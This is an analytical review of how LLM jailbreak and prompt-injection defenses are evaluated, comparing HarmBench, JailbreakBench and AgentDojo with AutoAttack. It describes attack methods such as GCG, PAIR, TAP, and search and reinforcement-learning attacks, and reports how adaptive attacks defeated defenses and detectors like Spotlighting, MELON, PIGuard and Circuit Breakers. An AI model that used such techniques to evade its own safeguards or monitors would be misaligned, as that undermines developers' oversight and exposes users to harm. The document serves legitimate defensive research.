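Passing such a test could be badly misleading, however. A test limited to GCG would have made R2D2's training look almost completely successful, although TAP still worked against the model most of the time. The attacks a test leaves out may also be easier to run than those it includes. Anyone can try rewording a request, while GCG requires the model's weights and a good deal of computing power.

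Researchers could instead narrow the set of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does this with ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 of its 100 requests on which judges are most accurate. Average accuracy rises to 70% from 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), so the judges are still wrong on 30% of responses that another judge has flagged. Dropping the harder requests could also exclude subtler harms. The paper suggests that propaganda may be harder to recognize than explicit violence. If requests for propaganda were dropped, a model could become worse at refusing them without lowering its score.

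A stricter definition of success can remove the need for a judge's opinion. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, HarmBench checks whether the response closely matches the original. This is far more objective, but the result depends on whether the model knows the text as well as whether it complies, so a weak model can look safe because it doesn't know the text. Mazeika and colleagues found higher attack success rates on these requests for the largest models, and suspect that smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text.

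## What do HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardize?

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both appeared in 2024, when researchers could hardly compare results across jailbreak papers. Mazeika and colleagues, who built HarmBench, found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work on automated attacks. One paper tested 40 requests and had people judge the responses, another tested 100 and used a trained classifier, and a third only checked for refusal phrases. Few papers compared the same attacks, so nobody knew which were strongest.

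HarmBench and JailbreakBench both standardize the requests, the scoring method and the response length, but they treat attacks very differently, and neither works like AutoAttack.

### The behaviors

Both suites call each harmful request a behavior. HarmBench has 510, of which 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. The text behaviors are 200 ordinary requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, and 100 that refer to a supplied passage, such as a profile of a particular person.

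Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's behaviors after studying the usage policies of four AI companies. They left out requests that people often make for good reasons, such as writing encryption code. They also wanted many requests that a search engine couldn't answer. In a small check, one of them searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several lists, and found answers to half of those from AdvBench, an older list, and to none of the HarmBench requests that come with a supplied passage.

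HarmBench reserves 100 behaviors for development and 410 for the final test. Researchers may not tune an attack or defense on the test behaviors, or on other requests with the same meaning. But the list is public, so following this rule depends on their honesty. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn that developers can train models on open prompts and raise their scores without making the models more robust.

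JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors, ten in each of ten categories. Its team wrote 55 of them and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and an earlier competition. It also pairs each harmful behavior with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a question about businesses that have misused donations.

The harmless requests help catch defenses that refuse too much, much as RobustBench reports accuracy on unaltered images. With no added defense, Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama 2 more than 60%. The team flags a defense only if it makes a model refuse more than 90%, so a defense could block most harmless questions on sensitive topics without being flagged. *JailbreakBench* calls this a simple sanity check and also recommends standard tests of usefulness.

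Lists of harmful requests can also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of combined attacks and defenses, found that newer models answer some of JailbreakBench's requests without any jailbreak. It suggests that some of these requests may no longer violate AI companies' policies, in which case a model that answers them isn't failing.

### The scoring

A HarmBench evaluation has three steps. The attack first writes one or more inputs, called test cases, for each behavior. The model then responds to each test case, always choosing the most likely next token. Finally, a judge decides which responses carry out the behavior. The ASR for one behavior is

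ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c( f_T(x_i), y ), summed over the N test cases

Here y is the behavior, g the attack and f the model. The test cases are x_1 to x_N, and f_T(x_i) is the model's T-token response to x_i. The judge c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

HarmBench's formula measures the share of test cases that succeed. Suppose an attack writes five test cases for each behavior, and exactly one of them works. The formula gives 20%, although an attacker who tried all five would succeed on every behavior. Nguyen and colleagues describe another common formula, which would give 100% because it counts a behavior as broken if any attempt succeeds.

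Mazeika and colleagues set the response length, T, at 512 tokens because they found that changing it could shift the ASR by up to 30% when the scoring looked for refusal phrases. Earlier papers had used different lengths, often without anyone noticing that it mattered. JailbreakBench also fixes the length, but at 150 tokens by default.

Each suite also supplies a judge. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 13B to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. They retrained it 15 times, each time adding cases on which the two models had disagreed. The resulting judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 using an earlier paper's instructions and 69.9% for a search for refusal phrases.

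An attack that gets feedback from the final judge may end up fooling the judge instead of jailbreaking the model. HarmBench therefore provides a second, slightly less accurate judge for attacks to use during their search. JailbreakBench bans attacks and defenses from using its official judge.

The JailbreakBench team chose that judge by testing six candidates on 200 responses to jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless examples. Three experts labeled the jailbreak responses. They agreed about 95% of the time, and the team used the majority label. The figures are percentages.

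| Judge | Agreement with labels | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0 | 9.0 | 60.9 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3 | 26.8 | 12.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7 | 11.6 | 5.5 |

The team chose Llama 3 70B as the judge. It beat GPT-4 by about one response in 300, but anyone can download its weights, so a company can't change the judge without notice.

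HarmBench's classifier did much worse here than in its designers' own test, partly because it flagged many of the 100 harmless examples. The order reversed in Mu's 2026 comparison. On the dataset that included refusals, HarmBench's classifier had an F1 score of 88.5%, while JailbreakBench's method had 81.2%, the lowest of the six judges, though it ran on a different language model from the official one. F1 falls if a judge flags too much or misses too much.

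*JailMeter* (2026), which introduces a rival judge, reports less favorable results for HarmBench. On the refusal-free dataset that Mu also used, HarmBench's method was right 79.7% of the time, but only 52.7% of the responses it flagged were real jailbreaks.

Together, these choices can have a very large effect. On Llama 2 7B, GCG, the attack that uses gradients to search for a string of tokens, succeeded 32.5% of the time in HarmBench and 3% in JailbreakBench. JailbreakBench attributes its generally lower GCG results to harder behaviors and a stricter judge. The shorter responses may also have contributed. Researchers therefore can't compare scores across the two suites.

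### The defenses

HarmBench's main comparison tests defenses that developers build into a model through training. JailbreakBench concentrates on what that comparison leaves out, test-time defenses, which developers add around a model without retraining it. Its software includes five:

- SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the input, changes some characters in each at random, and answers according to how the model responds to most of them.
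- A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds very improbable, such as the gibberish that GCG produces.
- Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the input and has a safety model inspect what remains.
- Synonym substitution replaces each word with a synonym with a probability of 5%.
- The last defense removes words that are not in an English dictionary.

The team standardized these defenses but not the code for attacking them, because it expected the right attack to differ from one defense to the next. Tramèr, a member of the team, had made the same argument about image classifiers in 2020.

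For the suite's first results, the team instead took inputs from attacks on the undefended models and replayed them with each defense in place. These are the success rates on Vicuna, in percent.

| Defense | PAIR | GCG | Handwritten template | Template with random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 80 | 90 | 89 |
| SmoothLLM | 55 | 4 | 73 | 68 |
| Perplexity filter | 69 | 3 | 90 | 88 |
| Erase-and-Check | 0 | 17 | 1 | 24 |
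| Synonym substitution | 22 | 11 | 17 | 2 |

*JailbreakBench* states that transferred attacks like these give only a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve. In the bottom row, a defense that replaces about one word in twenty reduced the random-search attack's success rate from 89% to 2%. But the attack had searched for inputs that worked with their exact wording. The 2% doesn't measure how well an attacker who knew about the defense would do, since they could search for inputs that still worked after random substitutions, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random resizing in images.

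The high attack success rates are more informative. The perplexity filter made almost no difference to three of the four attacks, so it fails even against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

### The attacks

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models, 29 of which take only text. The table gives the percentage success rates for five of the attacks on HarmBench's 200 ordinary text behaviors. AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request, and TAP explores several branches of rewrites. The last column covers inputs that TAP had developed against GPT-4, which the researchers reused on every model.

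| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | Stored TAP inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 90.0 | 89.5 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 |
| Orca 2 7B | 56.0 | 97.5 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| R2D2, trained to resist GCG | 0.0 | 10.5 | 57.5 | 76.5 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | not run | not run | 39.0 | 41.7 | 81.9 |
| Claude 2 | not run | not run | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

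Mazeika and colleagues concluded that no attack worked on every model and that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The second conclusion is less clear for Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, because no attack succeeded on more than 5% of all text behaviors on either model. Anthropic ran filters around these models that the researchers could not switch off, and PAIR and TAP were the only attacks in the comparison that searched against commercial models directly. The low rates could therefore reflect good safeguards or a lack of suitable attacks.

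GCG, AutoDAN or the stored TAP inputs had the highest success rate on the ordinary behaviors for 24 of the 29 text models, and PAIR or TAP had the highest for the other five. A set of these five attacks would therefore have included the strongest single attack on every model, which seems to support using a small ensemble.

That choice was made with hindsight, though, and the 29 models provide less evidence than 29 unrelated models would, because models from the same family had similar success rates. The attacks are also much less interchangeable than AutoAttack's. AutoAttack's most dependable component never fell more than 12 points short of the best of the four, while HarmBench's most dependable attack, the stored TAP inputs, fell 30.5 points short on Llama 2 7B. Leaving out one attack could therefore make a vulnerable model look quite safe.

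Choosing the attacks with the highest averages would not be enough either, because a good ensemble needs attacks that succeed where the others fail. A version of GCG that finds one string for many requests had the fourth-highest average but was not the best attack on any model. TAP had a lower average but was the best attack on R2D2. The averages are also hard to compare, since GCG's covers only models with public weights while PAIR's includes the Claude models, which were much harder to attack.

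JailbreakBench keeps an archive of past attack inputs, with the model's response, the judge's verdict and the attack's settings for each. Researchers can reuse these inputs or submit new ones. The benchmark has no fixed set of attacks to run, and the team puts no limits on an attack's settings.

JailbreakBench then lists the results on a leaderboard built on RobustBench's code. Like RobustML but unlike RobustBench, JailbreakBench has no standard attack that its maintainers run on every entry, so a low success rate may only mean that nobody tried hard to break the defense.

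### How researchers use the suites in 2026

Several recent papers use the suites mainly as lists of requests. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) takes 300 requests from HarmBench and tests them with six ready-made jailbreaks instead of HarmBench's attacks. *JailBound* (2026), which introduces a larger benchmark, runs several older ones for comparison. On the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reports an initial success rate of 15.5% with HarmBench and 7.0% with JailbreakBench.

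*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) tests a jailbreak detector on JailbreakBench's behaviors, using attack templates fixed in advance. It calls fixed templates the primary way to evaluate on such benchmarks, although the JailbreakBench team had wanted to support adaptive attacks. The paper acknowledges that its results guarantee nothing against adaptive attacks.

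A handful of papers is enough to show that "evaluated on HarmBench" may mean only that the requests came from HarmBench, though not to show how most researchers use the suites. Readers therefore can't rely on the phrase to learn which attacks a model faced, as they normally can with "evaluated with AutoAttack."

### Comparison with AutoAttack

Four properties made AutoAttack useful as a standard, and each suite has only some of them.

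| Property | AutoAttack | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack settings fixed in advance | Yes | Yes, for the attacks it includes | No |
| New search against each model | Yes | For 10 of 15 text attacks | Only if a researcher runs one |
| Worst case over attacks for each input | Yes | No, it averages | No, it lists attacks separately |
| Known cost | Fixed maximum for each image | No common budget | Reported afterward, with no limit |

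HarmBench comes closest on the first two. Its settings are fixed, but several of its methods originally used a commercial language model to write or judge attacks. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced these models with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and they acknowledge that this can make the attacks less effective. AutoAttack does not depend on the skill of another model.

Excluding the plain requests, there are 15 text attacks, and ten of them use the target model to search for new inputs. The other five include the stored TAP inputs and a collection of handwritten jailbreaks, which are static test sets. Only PAIR and TAP search for new inputs on GPT-4 and other commercial models.

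JailbreakBench reports attack effort better than HarmBench because it gives the average number of queries and tokens for most attacks. On Vicuna, PAIR needed 34 queries and about 12,000 tokens per behavior, while GCG needed 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens. However, JailbreakBench doesn't limit every attack to the same budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organization FAR.AI, ranks models by the estimated price of a reliable jailbreak.

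### Would a worst-case score help?

The missing worst-case score looks like the easiest part to add. Researchers could run all of HarmBench's attacks and count a behavior as broken if any of them succeeds, as AutoAttack does for images. On models with public weights, this test would combine fixed settings, new searches for attacks and a worst-case score.

HarmBench ranks models by their average attack success rate (ASR) over attacks. Ranking them by the strongest attack instead would change some conclusions. On the ordinary behaviors, GPT-4 Turbo's ASR averages 26.7% over the plain requests and the seven attacks that Mazeika and colleagues ran on it. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 35.8% on the same tests, so GPT-4 Turbo looks safer. But the strongest attack, which reuses stored inputs that TAP developed against GPT-4, succeeds on 81.9% of behaviors for GPT-4 Turbo and 60.3% for GPT-3.5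 Turbo. A real attacker would choose the attack that works best on the target, so the strongest attack's success rate is more relevant than the average.

Even the best single attack may understate how vulnerable a model is, because different attacks can succeed on different behaviors. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026), which tests nine fixed attacks on JailbreakBench's behaviors, notes that a new attack might beat each of the nine individually and still do worse than the best of the nine chosen separately for each behavior.

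An unreliable judge would make the worst-case score less reliable, however, because false successes add up over attacks as they do over repeated attempts. The *JailMeter* figures imply that HarmBench's method wrongly counted about a fifth of the unsuccessful responses in that test as successes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating a judge on the whole procedure, including the selection of the most successful response, not only on single responses.

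Running every attack would also be slow, since GCG alone takes days. Researchers could skip behaviors that an earlier attack had elicited, but this would save little time on a robust model, where most attacks fail.

The larger problem is that the set may not include the strongest attack. In JailbreakBench's tests on Llama 2 7B, PAIR and the handwritten template never succeeded, and GCG succeeded 3% of the time, so a worst-case score over those three would have been 3%. A fourth attack, which combines a different handwritten template with random search, succeeded 90% of the time. Its designers include Andriushchenko and Croce, who had also built Square Attack. HarmBench's original 18 methods do not include this attack, so a worst-case score over them could have missed most of these failures.

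## Do fixed suites discourage adaptive attacks?

HarmBench's original set of attacks left out a very strong one, and every fixed suite will have gaps like this. A more serious worry is that researchers with a suite to run will stop looking for attacks outside it.

This worry rests partly on the claim that good results on fixed tests are often misleading, for which there is strong evidence. It also assumes that shared suites lead researchers to rely on such tests more than they otherwise would. Broken defenses are only weak evidence for that, because it is a claim about why researchers work as they do.

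### Twelve defenses under a stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defenses fall into four groups:

- **Added text.** Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a passage that a gradient-based search has tuned to prevent harmful answers.
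- **Training on attacks.** Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injections.
- **Detectors.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate model to spot attacks.
- **Secrets.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, the outside material probably caused them.

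The attacks came from four families, which all repeat a cycle of proposing an input, scoring the response and building on the best attempts. The gradient-based attack was GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used only on RPO because they consider gradients unreliable for text. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model made 32 series of five attempts at each case, and training adjusted its weights to favor whatever scored well. The search attack had one language model rewrite earlier attempts and another grade the results, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth family was human attackers, who competed for prizes.

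Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day. For each defense they chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand so that a faulty judge couldn't inflate the results.

On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the search attack reached 96%. On HarmBench's requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Data Sentinel.

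PIGuard was a partial exception, since the search attack reached only 71% against it. But an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% with no defense.

The next table shows the success rates (%) of AgentDojo's standard stored attack and the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. MetaSecAlign is already a defended version of Llama 3.3 70B, so its first row shows results with only that defense.

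| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored | GPT-5 Mini, search | MetaSecAlign, stored | MetaSecAlign, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 5 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 1 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 4 | 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 6 | 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 4 | 95 |
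| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 4 | 82 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 0 | 64 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 84 |

The contrast between 1% and more than 95% is an extreme case. The 1% appears to come from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that already had its own defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting only lowered the stored attack's success from 30% to 28%, so the static test would not have made Spotlighting look effective there. On GPT-5 Mini, the stored attack never succeeded, even with no defense, so it could not show whether any defense helped.

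Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses based on added text don't make models more robust. Their GPT-5 Mini results don't clearly support this, because Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate on that model from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested.

The study covers many popular defenses, but it also leaves out those such as CaMeL, in which an agent settles on a plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the study's scenarios, an injection would have been certain to fail against such a design.

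### How much did knowledge of the defense matter?

Nasr and colleagues call all their attacks adaptive. Under the stricter definition from vision research, the search attack is often closer to a fixed attack algorithm. It learned from the target's responses and from the scores of any detector, but nobody tuned its settings for each defense. The reinforcement learning attack was more clearly adaptive, because the attacking model received the methods section of each defense's paper and people wrote a scoring rule to suit that defense.

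Only the results for MELON directly show how much an attack's success rate rises with knowledge of the defense. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it found injections that took effect only when the user's real request was present, and its success rate rose to 95%. The difference is about 15 of the 80 scenarios, but its exact size is uncertain because the search attack's results vary a lot between runs.

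The search attack rarely needed its full budget. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and the median successful attack took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defense. A suite that included this attack, with a budget of a few hundred queries, would have exposed most of the defenses the attack was used on. The study is strong evidence against relying on stored attacks, but much less so against fixed attack algorithms.

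### The human attackers

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with the search attack on 29 scenarios both had faced. For each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favored the human attackers. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and it counted as a human success if any of them succeeded, while the search attack had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search attack did better than the other two. A skilled crowd clearly beat one run of the search attack, but it's less clear that a typical expert would.

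The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, but they didn't know that a defense might be in place. Their success therefore doesn't show what people could do with full knowledge of a defense. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies give human testers that knowledge.

Most submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place. Counting a scenario as broken after one success makes sense if the attacker is determined and can keep trying. The success rate per submission matters more to a company that mainly faces casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful against them.

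### R2D2

R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG, did not learn from a stored list of attacks. Its designers kept a pool of 180 attack inputs, and at each training step they used GCG to improve eight of them against the current model. They then trained the model on those eight with two losses:

away = −log(1 − P(t | x))

toward = −log P(r | x)

Here x is the attack input, t is the compliant opening that GCG targets, and r is a standard refusal. The first loss makes the compliant opening less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. This training method is close to Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training for images.

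Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2 (5.5% in their detailed results), compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) later reported a 100% success rate against R2D2 with an adaptive attack.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4 judge the responses, while the 5.9% comes from HarmBench's requests and judge. But HarmBench's own tests with TAP had already revealed the weakness, so HarmBench would have misled only readers who looked just at the GCG results. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested including several different attacks in future training.

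Circuit Breakers failed in a similar way. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of jailbreak defenses, Schwinn and Geisler broke both released models on every request with only three changes to an attack that the defense's designers had already run. The designers had chosen a suitable attack but had not adapted it well enough to their defense.

### Smaller gaps in other studies

Other researchers have found smaller differences between stored attacks and attacks that respond to the target. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested several of the same defenses, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. On a small Qwen model, the most successful stored attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful automated search succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage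 points.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li changed only how long the attacker could continue, keeping the scenarios, models and scoring the same. Their attacker was a language model that saw the target's earlier responses. Its first attempts succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, and 15 rounds raised this to between 8.3% and 19.0%. Some of that increase must come from having more attempts, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from learning.

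An adaptive attack can also succeed more than twice as often as a fixed one and still fail most of the time. Against a defense called DRIFT, *AutoDojo* raised the success rate from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a ready-made attack broke 2 of the 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. A program that revised its injections broke 6, though it was allowed only 25 queries per scenario.

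These lower figures don't prove that the defenses in these studies are stronger. Attack success rates are lower bounds on a defense's vulnerability, and most of these attacks had smaller budgets than the one in the Nasr study. The models and defenses also differed.

One defense did hold up in a small adaptive test. Progent checks each action an agent wants to take against a set of rules outside the model, so an attacker can't succeed just by persuading the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent lowered the success rate of stored attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used a small, weak model and one handwritten attack template, so they treat the result as a single data point.

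*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a chatbot under nine defense setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but checking for known secrets is much easier than recognizing every kind of harmful answer.

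### Are the suites to blame?

A shared suite could plausibly discourage adaptive attacks. Running the suite takes less thought and skill than designing an adaptive attack, and it produces a number that reviewers recognize. If an adaptive attack works, the designer of the defense may have nothing left to publish. A low attack success rate on a well-known benchmark also makes it easier to treat the evaluation as finished.

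Some evidence fits this account. Nasr and colleagues write that AgentDojo comes only with static attacks, which existing defenses quickly beat, and that the designers of MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and MELON all tested their defenses on it. They also describe reusing fixed sets of known attacks as common practice, and consider the evaluation of language-model defenses worse than evaluation in vision research was a decade earlier. But they did not measure whether practice changed when shared suites appeared.

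Static testing is older than these suites. The Spotlighting defense came out in March 2024, three months before AgentDojo. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, researchers generally designed and tested such early defenses using fixed sets of handwritten injections. Without AgentDojo, later designers might have written their own lists, making their results harder to compare, as happened in work on jailbreaks before HarmBench.

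The suites also don't stop anyone from running better attacks. *JailbreakBench* lists support for adaptive attacks among its main aims and accepts any kind of attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues released their successful inputs in JailbreakBench's format. Nasr and colleagues themselves used AgentDojo to test eight of the twelve defenses they studied and HarmBench's behaviors to test two more.

Shared requests even helped them make their case. When a stored attack succeeds 1% of the time and a search attack 99% of the time on the same scenarios, the difference can't be due to easier scenarios. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) similarly used HarmBench's requests to test an attack that learns from its target. The attack succeeded 50% of the time with no defense and still succeeded 39.9% and 35.2% of the time against two existing defenses.

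Inexperience with adaptive attacks is not a good explanation for the weak evaluations either. David Wagner helped write the 2018 study that broke defenses based on obfuscated gradients, and later helped design both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin helped design StruQ and then helped lead the study that broke it.

Data Sentinel is an even clearer case. All five of its designers also worked on *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), which criticizes the designers of four other defenses for leaving out adaptive attacks. Data Sentinel's designers had tested it against both GCG and adaptive attacks, and found that it detected almost every attack. The reinforcement learning attack still got past it every time. Removing fixed suites would not have prevented this failure, because the designers had already gone beyond static tests.

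Researchers therefore seem to skip adaptive attacks more because good ones are difficult and expensive to build than because fixed suites discourage them. If so, cheaper attacks may change practice more than warnings about benchmarks. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT and wrote attacks tailored to each defense, raising success rates by up to 50–60%.

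Suites may still make the problem somewhat worse. To find out, someone could count how many defense papers included adaptive attacks before and after the suites appeared, and compare papers that used a suite with papers that didn't. Tramèr and colleagues counted adaptive evaluations for image defenses, but nobody seems to have made a similar count for language models.

### What researchers and developers do now

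Existing reviews offer only partial evidence on whether fixed suites discourage adaptive attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compares 28 benchmarks, frameworks and earlier surveys, and finds that 20 of them measure attacks only by success rate. That count doesn't show whether anyone adapted the attacks.

Reviews of particular kinds of defense are more informative, but they cover few papers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) discusses three defenses for agents that browse the web. One was trained against adaptive text attacks, another was tested against a single fixed instruction aimed at its detector, and the third's designers did not consider attacks tailored to it. Narisetty and colleagues write in their abstract that every defense of Progent's type has faced only static benchmarks, but they correct this in their main text,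 noting that Progent's designers had also tried adaptive attacks.

Individual defense papers from 2026 vary widely. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* relies on ready-made jailbreaks, while others go further:

- *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) uses attacks written before the defense was complete for its main results, then runs the attacking program again on the finished defense. For one type of risk, the defense lowered the success rate of the new attacks from 43.3% to 8.3%. For another, it lowered the rate only from 53.3% to 43.3%.
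- *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) bases every reported figure on an attacker who knows the defense, and names the one defense for which this was too expensive.
- *TriShieldRAG* (2026) complains that researchers use "adaptive" loosely, and describes its own attack as adaptive but minimal. The attack succeeds by leaving out a string that the defense looks for, so anyone who had read the defense's specification could have thought of it.

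These papers show that some researchers now take adaptive attacks seriously, but they don't show what share of researchers do. *Revisiting JBShield* calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. Shared tools are changing too. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing prompt-injection defenses, includes an attack that revises its injections based on how the defense responds.

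AI companies' reports also differ in whether they use fixed or adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 as an example of testing with a fixed set of attacks. Google DeepMind tested defenses for Gemini with adaptive attacks. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 from an adaptive attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Narisetty and colleagues give the success rates for prompt injection in coding tasks as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Reporting only the first figure would have made the model look much safer.

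Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) accept the criticism in a later version of *Meta-SecAlign*, which cites the Nasr study and states that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". They still report success rates below 10% for every stored attack they tried on the 70-billion-parameter model. They also ran GCG, which succeeded 98.1% of the time on the original Llama model, 53.8% on one trained with the earlier SecAlign method, and 47.1% on theirs.

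Chen and colleagues can therefore reasonably claim to have improved on the earlier method, at least against GCG. The search attack, however, broke the original Llama model in all 80 scenarios, with a median of 14 queries, and MetaSecAlign in 96% of them, with a median of 37. Against this attack, the defense increased the number of queries needed but rarely prevented a break.

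## Can a shared suite stay both current and comparable?

A chatbot that resists every attack in HarmBench's 2024 collection may still fail against one published last month. A suite's maintainers can add the new attack, but then the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. If a model's attack success rate (ASR) falls from 30% to 20% between two editions of a suite, the model may have become safer, or the new attacks may be less effective against it. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem as one reason to classify attacks systematically. The paper makes its case on behalf of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

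A suite that never changes gives comparable scores, but it becomes outdated. Developers can also train their models on its inputs, deliberately or by accident when public test sets end up in their training data.

Vision researchers could largely avoid this dilemma, because AutoAttack computes new inputs for each classifier and RobustBench keeps old models available for retesting. Old versions of commercial chatbots, however, often aren't available to retest.

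The simplest way to update a suite is to replace its stored inputs. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) automates this by using a small group of development models to turn harmful requests into attack inputs and select the ones to keep. Each run can produce a fresh test set, which helps against memorization, although each set is still static.

### Turning papers into working attacks

Updating the attack algorithms takes more work, because someone has to read each new paper and write code that fits the suite. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, give this job to AI agents:

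1. A planner reads the paper, along with the original code if it is public, and writes a detailed specification of the attack.
2. A coder turns the specification into a program and checks that it runs on at least one example.
3. An auditor compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it. If a step is missing or a setting is wrong, the coder tries again. After a fixed number of rounds, the program moves on even if the auditor still objects.
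4. The system runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to the paper's and compares the two success rates. If the new rate is more than 10 points too low, another agent gets one chance to fix the program.

Converting an attack took 28.2 minutes on average, and 82% of runs finished within an hour. Fang and colleagues say adding attacks by hand can take weeks or months.

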